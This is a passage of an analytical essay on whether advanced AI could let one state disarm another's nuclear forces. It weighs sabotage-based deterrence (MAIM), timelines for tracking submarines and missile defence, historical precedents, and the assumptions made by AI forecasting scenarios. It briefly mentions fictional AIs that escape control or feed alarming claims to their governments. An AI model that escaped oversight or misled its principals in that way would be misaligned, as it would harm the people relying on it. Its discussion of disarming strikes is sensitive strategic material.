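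The other nuclear states barely appear as nuclear powers. India and Israel join Russia in calling for a pause. OpenBrain's best models are initially kept secret from Britain, which then gets limited access as an American intelligence ally. France is at most one of the European countries whose leaders complain, and Pakistan and North Korea play no part in the plot. In the AI Futures Project's later story, India and Pakistan use an escaped AI, but the story doesn't explore how that affects their deterrents.

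These omissions make sense if the subject is who builds superintelligence first, but less so if it is nuclear war, because a small arsenal may become vulnerable long before a large one. Pakistan, for example, worries mainly about India. Even if Pakistan didn't believe in superintelligence, it might fear for its mobile missiles if India bought or borrowed American AI that was good at tracking trucks. Russia and China might still feel safe.

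Britain and France are allies of the United States, the likely leader, so they have good reason to ask for access to its AI and little reason to make threats. North Korea is not a US ally and has the smallest arsenal of any nuclear power, so it might react much earlier than China. A single "trailing power" therefore can't represent all of these countries.

### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang give the fullest theory of how trailing powers will behave, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that no great power will let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence. Other states have a reason to disable a rival's project whether it would let the rival dominate them or produce an AI that escapes control and endangers everyone. Fear of being disabled should therefore discourage anyone from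 starting such a project.

The theory distinguishes two kinds of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state can overpower its rivals in most ways, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys infrastructure, but their nuclear deterrents still work. With a "strategic monopoly", it can defeat the deterrents too. This distinction could help a trailing power decide how to respond, but the same AI project might produce either advantage, and the trailing power would have to decide before knowing which.

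Hendrycks and his co-authors give an example of an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly serious steps:

1. **Espionage.** Spies read the AI company's messages and get into its staff's devices and buildings.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Agents steal the model or quietly spoil its training, perhaps by making chips fail more often.
3. **Overt cyberattack.** Hackers delete code or disable a data centre or its power plant.
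4. **Physical attack.** Missiles or other weapons hit data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. **Broader hostilities.** The state attacks many data centres or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

The list doesn't name nuclear weapons, but its last step could include them. The strategy refers to "existing escalation ladders", and for nuclear powers those end in nuclear war. MAIM is also meant to exist alongside nuclear deterrence.

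The physical step would be harder for China than the ladder suggests. The United States could hit Chinese data centres with conventional cruise missiles launched from submarines or aircraft. China's intercontinental missiles are designed for nuclear warheads, so American officers who saw one heading for Virginia would have to assume it was nuclear, even if it carried conventional explosives, and might think a nuclear war had begun. China could use saboteurs instead.

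*Superintelligence Strategy* also has a diagram of how an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence could end. In one branch, the project gets ahead of China without being sabotaged. The Americans keep control while AIs improve their successors, but get neither superintelligence nor a decisive weapon. The balance of power hardly changes, but China still treats the attempt as a severe escalation. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider extreme escalation the typical result of such a project, and human extinction the worst.

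That branch is plausible because governments often react to what they think a rival intends. But the diagram doesn't show how far the escalation would go. It could mean a diplomatic crisis, a blockade of Taiwan or a nuclear war.

MAIM's supporters want to keep both sides vulnerable. They recommend putting data centres far from cities, letting rivals inspect them, and agreeing not to bury them in hardened bunkers. They compare this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences so that both superpowers stayed exposed to retaliation. They think a secret bunker would be impractical anyway, because building underground could cost several hundred billion dollars in total and take three to five times as long, giving a rival plenty of time to interfere. *AI 2040* describes data centres governed by a treaty based on much the same idea.

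### Would anyone see the danger in time?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in an April 2025 critique of MAIM that deterrence needs a red line that rivals can recognise, and that they must be able to detect when someone crosses it. In its view, automated AI research is a poor choice of red line because it happens inside a company's computers and could look like ordinary research from outside. Another country might not be sure the line had been crossed until it had too little time to respond.

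Nuclear attacks are easier to deter than dangerous AI projects, partly because everyone can tell whether a nuclear weapon has exploded on a city. An AI project becomes dangerous gradually, and Delaney points out that a country could enlarge its training runs in steps too small to seem worth a war.

He also replies that an unclear line can still deter, as it does when Russian pilots fly near NATO countries without knowing exactly what would get them shot down. He adds that a state can show where its limits are by starting with small attacks, which leaves time to negotiate before anyone uses missiles.

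Both replies work better against a slow project than a fast one. A Russian pilot who goes too far loses an aircraft, and the two sides can settle the matter afterwards. But if an intelligence explosion took only weeks, a government that waited through several rounds of warnings might act too late. That fear could push it to skip the lower steps, even if it would have preferred to start with a cyberattack.

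Making AI projects easier to inspect would reduce that fear. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for American AI companies. If Chinese spies can see the work and Chinese hackers can interfere with it, China has less need to resort to bombing. But weaker security would also make the model easier to steal, so the recommendation is hard to accept for a government that also wants to stay ahead.

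### The IAPS estimate

Delaney turns the theory into three premises about China and the United States and gives each a rough probability, assuming the premises before it are true.

- **China expects to lose nearly everything (70%).** It believes that if only the United States has superintelligence, the Communist Party will fall or China will stop being a great power.
- **China attacks effectively (60%).** Its sabotage delays American AI by at least six months.
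- **The United States backs down (60%).** It slows its AI programme to avoid a world war.

Multiplying these numbers gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as claimed. Delaney doesn't calculate the chances of the other outcomes, but they can be worked out from the same numbers.

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose nearly everything | 0.3 | 30% |
| China expects it but doesn't delay American AI by six months | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
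| China delays American AI and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
| China delays American AI and the United States doesn't back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |

China could cause a six-month delay with cyberattacks alone, so the last row isn't the chance of nuclear war. The second row includes cases where China does nothing, but also cases where it fires missiles at data centres and misses. The figures are one person's rough judgements, so their exact values matter less than the two separate ways a crisis could turn violent.

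The list of possible Chinese attacks is more explicit than the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*. It starts with cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, followed by frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers and then conventional missile strikes. The last two steps are small nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and nuclear explosions high above the United States to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Delaney thinks each step is less likely than the one before.

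An electromagnetic pulse attack may be harder than it sounds. Delaney reports that people think a few explosions would cause very widespread damage and set AI back by years. Michael Vermeer estimated for RAND that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. The contiguous United States is about a twentieth of the world's land, so by that ratio China would need roughly 75 warheads, about an eighth of its stockpile. It would also still face American retaliation.

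Delaney's main reason to doubt the first premise is that even superintelligence might struggle to disarm China's nuclear forces. China could isolate its launch system from outside networks, and an attack by tiny drones on its missiles might leave dozens of warheads usable. If China trusted its deterrent, it would have less reason to attack American data centres. Strengthening that deterrent is therefore an alternative to sabotage, and probably a safer one for both countries.

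Whether China attacks would also depend on what it expected America to do afterwards. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AIs to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any replacement AI that lacked that rule. This would address China's fear that its government would be overthrown, but only if China believed the rule was real and permanent. American leaders might also dislike giving up the option.

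*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the risks of a race, particularly if the leader can't credibly promise not to dominate others. The paper presents the usual case for racing as a game between two countries. If both hold back, each scores 3, and if both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0.

The game assumes that the country that scores 0 accepts its loss. Suppose instead that it might start a war, leaving the winner with −10. If the chance of war is p, racing alone is worth 4 − 14p on average, which falls below 3 once p is more than about 7%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their scores has meaning, and the −10 is invented, so the 7% isn't a real-world estimate. But the example does show how a fairly small chance of war can cancel the benefit of winning.

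### What the exercises have tested

Tabletop exercises could show how people behave when they think their country is falling behind, but the published ones on AGI reveal little about nuclear decisions. RAND has the largest programme. Rich Girven reports 52 runs in a year, with nine crisis scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasts two hours, so the average is about 13 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total number of runs in the hundreds.

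The most relevant scenario is Two Moonshots, which Smith and colleagues ran six times. The players advise the American president. They first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second round, an American company asks for government support because it believes it has already reached AGI.

In the first round, the United States was the country that might fall behind. Players who feared China more than AI wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with Beijing. How much risk players would accept depended on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead.

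Some of the options the players discussed could have damaged crisis stability with China, but the takeaways Smith and colleagues published include no nuclear threats or strikes. This is weak evidence of restraint, because the players were choosing recommendations in a two-hour meeting and nobody played a Chinese government that could respond.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), used a design better suited to this question. Its games, run in early 2023, put people with at least ten years of national security experience into crises between nuclear powers and varied how much they knew about the rival's use of AI. The same method could test reactions to an AGI race, which these games did not cover. Researchers could tell some teams that their submarines were safe and others that their submarines might soon be visible, then count how many teams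 in each group raised their nuclear alert or threatened to fire.

### What nuclear states did when they feared for their deterrent

Without such experiments, the best evidence is how governments have behaved. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to stop incoming nuclear missiles, partly from space. If it had worked, the Soviet Union might have lost its ability to retaliate.

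Soviet leaders reacted in several ways but did not attack. Their scientific advisers argued that decoys, extra warheads and weapons against satellites would cost less than the shield. In 1987 the Soviet Union launched a test version of an orbital laser weapon, which failed to reach orbit. Mikhail Gorbachev also tried to bargain. His 1986 summit with Reagan in Reykjavik broke down largely because he wanted to confine SDI research to the laboratory. The following year he stopped making this a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the two countries signed one.

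Russia responded to later American defences by building new weapons. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, Moscow announced the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new delivery systems, including a manoeuvring glide vehicle, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo, and linked them to American missile defence. All three could avoid defences designed to stop ordinary missile warheads.

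China has mostly added missiles and silos. In 2021, researchers using satellite images found about 320 new silos in three large fields. China's stockpile has since grown from about 350 warheads to 620. China is also preparing for launch on warning. Beijing hasn't fully explained the build-up publicly. Many analysts think it is happening partly because China fears American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons, but China may also want more freedom to act against Taiwan.

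Russia and China have both objected to Golden Dome, the American missile shield that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025, which includes interceptors in space. In a joint statement that May, they called the project deeply destabilising. China's foreign ministry later urged Washington to abandon it. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder: he called it America's sovereign decision and urged renewed talks on strategic stability. In September Putin offered to keep to the limits of the New START treaty for a year after it expired, but told officials to watch American plans for interceptors in space. None of these statements threatened an attack on the shield.

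These cases suggest that a worried nuclear power first protests, negotiates and builds weapons rather than attacking. New missiles can restore a state's ability to retaliate without starting a war, though its rivals may mistake them for preparations to attack. A first strike risks immediate destruction. Most of the scenarios move quickly from failed diplomacy to war or surrender, so they probably give too little attention to the arms buildup that would happen in between.

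Governments have considered attacking early, however. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that even the pacifist Bertrand Russell once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In 1969, during a border conflict, Soviet officials sounded out foreign governments about an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. In each case, the target was a weaker country that might catch up. A state losing the AI race would have to attack a stronger one, which is more dangerous, but it might think it had more to lose by waiting.

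Another weakness of the SDI comparison is that the shield never came close to working, so the Soviet Union never had to decide what to do when its missiles were about to become useless. It also had years to prepare, while a country that expected to lose its deterrent within months couldn't dig hundreds of silos in time. New silos wouldn't help much anyway if the country feared that an AI would disable its command system.

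A nuclear power that is losing the race could quickly change its launch rules. It might give more officers permission to fire, adopt launch on warning, or let a computer order retaliation. The Soviet Union took a step in this direction when it brought its Perimeter system into service in the mid-1980s, when it feared a sudden strike on its leadership. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, despite several governments' assurances that humans will stay in control. It adds that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quicker to fire in a crisis.

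Such changes might deter an attack, but they leave less time to catch a mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that didn't exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so.

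## How soon could arsenals be neutralised, and is the schedule plausible?

A nuclear power needs time to dig silos, hide its launchers or change its launch rules. Most of the scenarios date the arrival of superintelligence, but none gives a date when a rival's arsenal would become vulnerable. The clearest estimate comes from outside the scenarios. Govind Pimpale, an AI policy researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, argued in AI Frontiers in June 2026 that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s.

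| Text | Superintelligence arrives | Rival arsenals become vulnerable | Lead said to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | By the end of the 2020s | Not stated | One to three years, or perhaps months |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | November 2027 | Not stated | Not stated, though officials ask whether six months is enough for hacking |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | April 2028 | Not stated | Not stated |
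| *AI 2040: Plan A* | 2040, or 2030 without the deal | Not stated | Not stated |
| "Arms Race" | Expected before 2029 | Left open | Not stated |
| AI Frontiers | Not required | Mid-2030s | "Large", with no figure |

The last row doesn't depend on superintelligence. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, Pimpale sets the attack between 2032 and 2038 and assumes only that AI can do most programming and routine office work, quickly and around the clock.

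### Designing a weapon and fielding it

A new weapon can "arrive" as a finished design, a working prototype or a force that is ready to fight, and years may separate these stages. AI could greatly shorten the design stage, but *AI 2027* recognises that the later stages are harder to speed up. In its scenario for February 2028, AIs design new robots at superhuman speed, and progress then depends on how fast people can buy, assemble and move equipment.

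Pimpale explains the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: speeding up one part of a job helps little once the other parts take up most of the time. Suppose a ten-year weapons programme spends six years on design and four on building and testing. If AI makes the design work 100 times faster, it takes about three weeks, and the programme still lasts just over four years. A further 100-fold speedup in design would save at most those three weeks.

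The table gives Pimpale's estimates for both sides, which already assume a lot of help from AI.

| Task | Who has to do it | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Field new reconnaissance satellites | Attacker | At least one or two years |
| Build a system for tracking submarines | Attacker | 2–4 years |
| Build a good enough missile defence | Attacker | 3–5 years |
| Hide mobile launchers in mesh tunnels and among decoys | Defender | A few months |
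| Field newly designed submarines | Defender | 5–7 years at best |

A country could therefore hide its missile trucks well before the attacker's satellites were all in orbit, but it couldn't replace its submarines in time. This would leave China better placed than Britain, which relies only on submarines for its nuclear weapons.

Pimpale thinks an attacker would need two to five years after gaining a big enough lead. Two years looks too short, because the plan depends on missile defence to stop whatever survives the first strike, and missile defence takes at least three years.

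The attacker might also need to prepare more warheads. Pimpale cites a 2006 study by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who calculated that destroying Russia's fixed nuclear forces would take 2,890 warheads. The United States now deploys 1,770. It has more in storage, but crews would have to load them onto missiles and bombers, and Russia might notice. More accurate missiles would reduce the number needed.

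*AI 2027* moves much faster than any of this. Agent-5 promises that within a few months there will be weapons that can resist China's, and *AI 2027* assumes that superintelligences could convert factories about five times faster than countries did in the Second World War. If the same factor applied to missile defence, three to five years would become seven months to a year. Some of that reduction would count AI's help twice, since Pimpale's figures already include it.

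The paper calls its factor of five a reasonable guess. It bases this partly on a remark by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the normal time, though it takes the remark with "a massive grain of salt". Even if the remark is accurate, building a data centre on its owner's land is different from deploying equipment that has to work in waters an enemy navy patrols.

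### What 3,000 undersea drones would have to do

*AI 2027* guesses that neutralising a rival's missile submarines might take a few thousand undersea drones. In its scenario, factories are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

A million robots a month is about 1,400 an hour. At that rate, 3,000 drones would take just over two hours. Even if each drone needed as much factory time as 100 ordinary robots, the whole fleet would take about nine days, so mass production is not the bottleneck in this scenario.

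Just getting the drones into position would take much longer. San Francisco is roughly 5,400 nautical miles from Shanghai, so a drone travelling at five knots to stay quiet would need about six weeks to cross the Pacific. Ships or aircraft could carry the drones part of the way, but somebody would be more likely to notice.

The drones then have to find the submarines. Pimpale mentions a Chinese magnetic sensor that could detect a submarine from 6 kilometres away. A drone carrying this sensor could watch about 113 square kilometres at a time, so 3,000 drones could watch at most 340,000 square kilometres. If the submarines could be anywhere in 80 million square kilometres of ocean, the drones would cover less than half a percent of it.

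The same fleet looks much more effective against China. Russian and Chinese missile submarines mostly stay in "bastions", areas near their own coasts where surface ships and aircraft can protect them. The Yellow Sea, one of the areas China uses, covers about 380,000 square kilometres, so 3,000 drones could watch nearly 90% of it. But the drones would be within reach of the Chinese navy, which would presumably start destroying them. China would have a harder search than the United States, because American submarines spread out across the deep ocean.

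An alternative is to wait outside a port and follow each submarine as it leaves. American attack submarines did this in the Cold War. Soviet crews responded by leading them past friendly ships and sensors, which could hear the American submarines. A small drone would be harder to hear, but it would need enough power to keep up for months. According to Pimpale, diesel engines are too noisy, and small nuclear power sources might take a year or more to develop.

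Communication may be the worst problem, and it is where a drone differs most from a factory robot. In *AI 2027*, the new robots are smarter than humans only while large AIs in data centres control them over the internet. Without a connection, they fall back on smaller AIs that can handle most simple jobs. Seawater blocks nearly all radio signals, so an undersea drone would have to rely on its smaller AI just when it needed to tell a submarine from a decoy. (On-board AI might be much better by the end of 2028, but the authors don't discuss this.)

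The attack order also has to reach every drone at about the same time. Very low frequency radio reaches only tens of metres below the surface. Extremely low frequencies go deeper but carry data so slowly that a full order would take hours to send. The attacker could set the attack time in advance, but then it might be unable to call off the attack if something went wrong.

Nuclear weapons can't make up for poor tracking at sea. A one-megaton depth charge destroys a modern submarine within about 2.25 miles, an area of about 16 square miles. If all 620 of China's warheads were one-megaton depth charges, they would cover an area about the size of Vermont. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay posted on GreaterWrong, makes the same point about China's small stockpile.

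### The case that defenders can keep up

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will solve these problems for the attacker. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy said the most plausible way it could do so is by combining faint evidence from sonar, magnetic detectors, intercepted messages and satellites that look for a submarine's wake on the surface. No single source would have to locate a submarine on its own, because the software would pick out a pattern across all of them.

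A submarine's owner can interfere with every part of efforts to detect it. The owner can jam sensors, sabotage them in contested waters, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Nuclear submarines are already so hard to hear that they sometimes collide with each other, and submarines are getting quieter while commercial shipping makes the oceans noisier.

Many land-based defences need little technology. A country can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers and drive the real ones faster, and in a crisis it could shoot down the satellites overhead. Lalwani also mentions the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who has argued that AI could help armies deceive sensors as well as interpret their data. An attacker that appeared to have found every launcher still couldn't be sure how many were fakes.

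Command systems are also hard to destroy. Governments use separate networks running different software, and some bunkers are about 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy says an attacker can already find those bunkers but couldn't destroy them with a direct nuclear hit. But Pimpale estimates that a 9.6-megaton bomb designed to penetrate the ground could destroy even the deepest known ones. The attacker would have to develop such a bomb and find a way to deliver it, because it would probably be too heavy for an ordinary missile.

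The Cold War gives some support to both views. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, because they were noisy and for years had to pass through a narrow stretch of the Atlantic lined with American microphones. In the mid-1980s the commander of the US Pacific Fleet felt able to do "a body count" of them. A secret American study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, a new type of missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

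The oceans have been fairly transparent to one side before, and could be again. But the United States didn't attack, even when two parts of the Soviet arsenal looked vulnerable. Winter-Levy says US tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike. The Soviet Union also had time to respond by building longer-range missiles and keeping its submarines closer to home.

Very fast AI progress might remove that time. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the key question is whether one state can turn AI into military advantage faster than others can adapt. If it can, windows of vulnerability could open. But he thinks the attacker would also be slow, because its armed forces would have to test the new systems, rewrite their plans and persuade a leader to gamble on them. He thinks nobody can know how long this would take.

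That seems right about today's armed forces. A government that had relied on superintelligent advice for a year might trust it more quickly, as American commanders do in the race ending of *AI 2027*. But trust doesn't replace a test against real submarines, and the attacker can't run one without revealing itself.

### The case for a disarming strike in the mid-2030s

Pimpale's main argument in AI Frontiers is that nuclear deterrence has lasted because the equipment for a disarming strike costs too much, and that most of this cost is skilled office work that AI could do. The article cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spent 28–48% of their money on research and development and another 21–22% on administration. Both categories consist largely of mental labour.

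The article measures the effect with a "cost-exchange ratio", which compares the price of a weapon with the price of countering it. In its example, a country building a missile shield loses the contest when a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, but wins if AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000.

The example assumes that only one country's costs fall. The last two rows of this table show what happens if the missile's owner also has useful AI.

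| Situation | Interceptor | Missile | Cost of stopping $1 worth of missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10 million | $1 million | $10 |
| Only the shield's builder has advanced AI | $100,000 | $1 million | $0.10 |
| AI also cuts the missile's cost tenfold | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1 |
| AI cuts both costs a hundredfold | $100,000 | $10,000 | $10 |

If both countries benefit equally, the balance between them does not change, so the gap between their AI matters more than how good the leader's AI is.

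American missile defence would have to improve a great deal. The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its whole territory, each with about a 55% chance of hitting a warhead. Firing four at each warhead raises the chance to 96%, but then the supply runs out after 11 warheads, and one surviving submarine could launch dozens. Pimpale expects AI to cut the price of an interceptor from about $70 million to $3 million. A country could then afford hundreds, each releasing tens of small "kill vehicles" that steer into separate warheads.

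The bigger proposal is to put about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, where they could hit missiles just after launch. So many are needed because most interceptors are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. Pimpale estimates that stopping a single missile takes 10,000 interceptors in orbit, and stopping ten fired from the same place takes 100,000. Stopping all the missiles from a submarine that carries 20 would take 200,000.

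The estimated cost of 100,000 interceptors is $20 billion. Half of that is for launching them, at $100 a kilogram for interceptors weighing a tonne each, and half is for building them, at $100,000 apiece. Both unit prices are guesses about the future. At the current launch price of $1,600 a kilogram, and if each interceptor cost what the US government expected in 1988, the total would be roughly $250–310 billion.

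Even that is less than half of what the United States spends on defence in a year, so Pimpale's argument doesn't fail if the guesses are too optimistic. But the estimate leaves out sensors, maintenance and replacements. Winter-Levy mentioned a possible American shield costing $3.5 trillion over 20 years that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. The two figures cover different things, but a 175-fold difference shows how much the estimate depends on AI making space hardware cheap.

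Launching the interceptors would also take a while. Together they would weigh 100,000 tonnes, so at 100 tonnes per rocket they would need 1,000 launches, or nearly one a day for three years.

To find submarines, AI Frontiers proposes two kinds of satellite:

- **Radar satellites** would look for wakes on the surface, day or night and through cloud. The United States plans to launch the first of a new series in 2028, and Pimpale thinks either it or China could have continuous coverage by 2030. A submarine moving slowly at depth leaves much less of a wake.
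- **Laser satellites** could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but they can't see through cloud or sea ice.

The radar satellites could also track mobile launchers, which is easier because trucks are visible from above. The article concedes that satellites would sight submarines only occasionally, so following them would still require underwater drones, with the difficulties that involves.

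The plan also relies on both surprise and a strong missile shield, which an attacker probably could not have together. Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind, because mobile launchers are then in their garrisons and few submarines are at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the rival's coast could arrive in under ten minutes, before leaders had time to respond. But an attacker could not hide 100,000 interceptors, and by the time they were in orbit, the rival would have had years to disperse its launchers, send more submarines to sea and move to launch on warning.

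### How good is the defender's AI?

In a 2025 study of submarine detection, Tom Stefanick concluded that missile submarines would probably remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. Winter-Levy cites this as support. Pimpale accepts that it may be right in an ordinary contest, but argues that AI could put one country many years ahead of the other.

They therefore disagree mostly about the size of the gap. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect nuclear powers to use AI in their own cyber defences, and they think many other countermeasures work without advanced AI. Pimpale imagines either the United States or China "significantly ahead" of the other, without saying by how many months or years. In this scenario, Russia uses freely available models several years behind the best.

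Pimpale's estimate is hard to use in defence of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Pimpale's attacker needs at least two years to build its forces, but the Chinese AI in *AI 2027* is two months behind the American one in August 2027 and at most three months behind in November. China's AI would have plenty of time to work on countermeasures while American satellites and interceptors were still being built.

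Kokotajlo and his co-authors could reply that three months is a long time during an intelligence explosion. The AIs in their scenario make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week by September 2027, so a three-month lead might equal 13 years of ordinary research. American weapons designs might then be far better than China's. But American factories would be only three months ahead, unless the better designs also made the factories grow much faster.

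*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is more useful here because it distinguishes between the nuclear powers. It argues that the United States probably couldn't overcome China's deterrent even if it won the race to AGI. China's own AI would give it new defences and keep the Americans unsure whether a strike would work. That uncertainty would give China time to build more defences, which would in turn give it more time.

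According to the essay, Russia's far larger arsenal would give it more time, but it could not use that time well because it has hardly any AI industry. It might eventually collapse politically under economic and military pressure, as the Soviet Union did. Smaller nuclear powers are even easier to overwhelm because they have fewer warheads and depend more on trade with the leading countries.

The essay probably underestimates Russia. Mesh tunnels and decoys don't require frontier AI, and Russia could buy or copy Chinese models. Still, the essay's ranking of arsenals is more convincing than a single date for all of them would be. A shield that could stop 60 North Korean warheads might arrive many years before one that could handle Russia's arsenal.

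### How AI progress compares with the dates

AI's progress in software has stayed fairly close to the *AI 2027* scenario so far. In the scenario's 2026 chapters, the best AI is excellent at programming but easily loses focus and needs careful management, and it makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster. By December 2026, real AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It had also solved famous open problems in mathematics. It is harder to tell whether AI has made research 50% faster.

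The dates that matter most for nuclear weapons are still in the future. The story has an automated programmer arriving in January 2027, a superhuman AI researcher that September, and robot factories a year later. Accurate predictions for 2026 are therefore weak evidence for the later chapters. The story's authors warn that the progress they describe in 2027 could happen up to five times faster or slower. At the slow end, it would last until the end of 2031.

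They also moved their dates back by about a year in 2025. In the 2026 plan, the team moved them back again and put superintelligence in 2030 if governments make no deal. The table adds two possible building times to the old and new dates.

| Superintelligence arrives | If building takes one year | If building takes 3–5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2028, as in the slowdown ending | 2029 | 2031–2033 |
| 2030, the 2026 estimate | 2031 | 2033–2035 |

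The one-year column uses the authors' assumption about converting factories, and the other uses Pimpale's estimate for missile defence. Both columns give the earliest dates for having the equipment. They don't include time for training or testing, and they assume the rival does nothing effective in the meantime.

Pimpale's starting date may be too late. In 2026, Pimpale estimated that AI could complete one-hour programming tasks with 80% reliability and expected it to complete tasks of several days by the early 2030s. By December 2026, models were completing many day-long tasks, though not necessarily with 80% reliability. If AI that can automate most engineering work arrives in 2028 instead of the mid-2030s, three to five years of building would end between 2031 and 2033.

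Faster software progress lets the work start earlier, but it doesn't by itself speed up construction. The first of the new American radar satellites is due in 2028. A much better AI model in 2027 wouldn't get it into orbit sooner unless it sped up manufacturing, testing and the launch schedule.

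## Which nuclear assumptions are stated, and which are left out?

A country with all the satellites, drones and interceptors it needed could still fail to disarm a rival, because success also depends on people's decisions. The rival might launch on warning, or attack before the equipment was ready. The leading country's own president might decide that the plan was too dangerous. Anyone who predicts that superintelligence will end nuclear deterrence has to assume something about these choices, whether or not they state the assumption.

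### Nine assumptions

In the table, "argued" means the text gives a reason for the assumption, however brief. "Asserted" means it states the assumption without a reason, and "implied" means a passage points to the assumption or depends on it without stating it. "Absent" means the text doesn't make the assumption. "Not needed" appears only under *AI 2040*, where no country disarms another. That column is based on Kokotajlo's explanation of the plan to 80,000 Hours and Alexander's in Astral Codex Ten.

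| Assumption | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027*, race ending | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines can be found | Asserted: sensors "could locate even the quietest" | Asserted: 2028 footnote on undersea drones | Absent | Not needed |
| Mobile missiles can be found | Asserted: "similarly for mobile missile launchers" | Implied: same footnote, on Agent-5 as intelligence analyst | Absent | Not needed |
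| Interception works at scale | Argued: Iran's attack on Israel, and thousands of interceptors per missile | Absent: in 2029 there are new interceptors, but also missiles that are harder to stop | Absent | Not needed |
| Command systems can be disabled | Asserted: hacking "could shut down pre-superintelligence militaries" | Implied: officials wonder in August 2027 if hacking could leave a rival "blind and defenseless" | Implied: same question, and Safer-3 on destroying China "from the inside" | Not needed: governments hand over the missiles willingly |
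| The rival does not launch on warning | Implied: drones sabotage its forces "surreptitiously" | Absent | Absent | Not needed |
| The rival does not strike during the transition | Implied: China waits for an American offer, despite "tremendous" incentives to strike first | Implied: China asks for a pause in November 2027, then joins the arms build-up | Asserted: "Perhaps China won't go to war after all" | Argued: the deal stops anyone from getting far ahead |
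| Other nuclear states stay out | Asserted: "other adversaries" take the deal too | Implied: the rest of the world "watches the buildup in horror" | Implied: Russia hints at countermeasures, then drops out of the story | Argued: they join as observers, since they can do little with AI |
| Leaders know how vulnerable they are | Asserted: "They'll know they won't win" | Absent: each side's AI feeds it alarming claims about the other | Implied: the President relies on Safer-3's forecast | Argued, for AI only: companies publish their research |
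| The leading country would accept some retaliation | Absent: it wins "without taking significant casualties" | Absent | Implied: the President bets on a deal "before it goes nuclear" | Rejected: fear of nuclear attack is a reason to negotiate |

Some of these marks are disputable. The line about China not going to war, for example, describes what a fictional president thinks. But changing a few marks wouldn't alter the pattern much. Of the 27 marks for Aschenbrenner and the two endings of *AI 2027*, only one is "argued".

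Aschenbrenner states more of his assumptions than Kokotajlo and his co-authors, mainly because he claims more. He writes that the leading country could disarm a rival, so he has to suggest how. In *AI 2027*, nobody tries to disarm a rival. The plan in *AI 2040* looks better supported because it avoids the assumptions in the five hardest rows of the table.

None of the forecasts states the assumption that the rival won't launch on warning, and it is hard to reconcile with the assumption about disabling command systems. In 2022, North Korea announced that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, quotes the statement as a sign that the country might want some automation in its nuclear forces. The statement may be a bluff, but any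 plan to disable North Korea's arsenal by hacking would depend on its being one.

### Deterrence goes missing from the debate

Eight days before *AI 2027* came out, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib complained in Lawfare that debates about military AGI ignore deterrence. Their article, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), named Aschenbrenner as one of the few people to have taken up the question, but they weren't convinced by his answer. They pointed out that warheads and missiles can work with technology from the 1950s, and that nobody can directly hack a weapon that isn't connected to a network. They allowed that an AI might hack the systems that carry launch orders.

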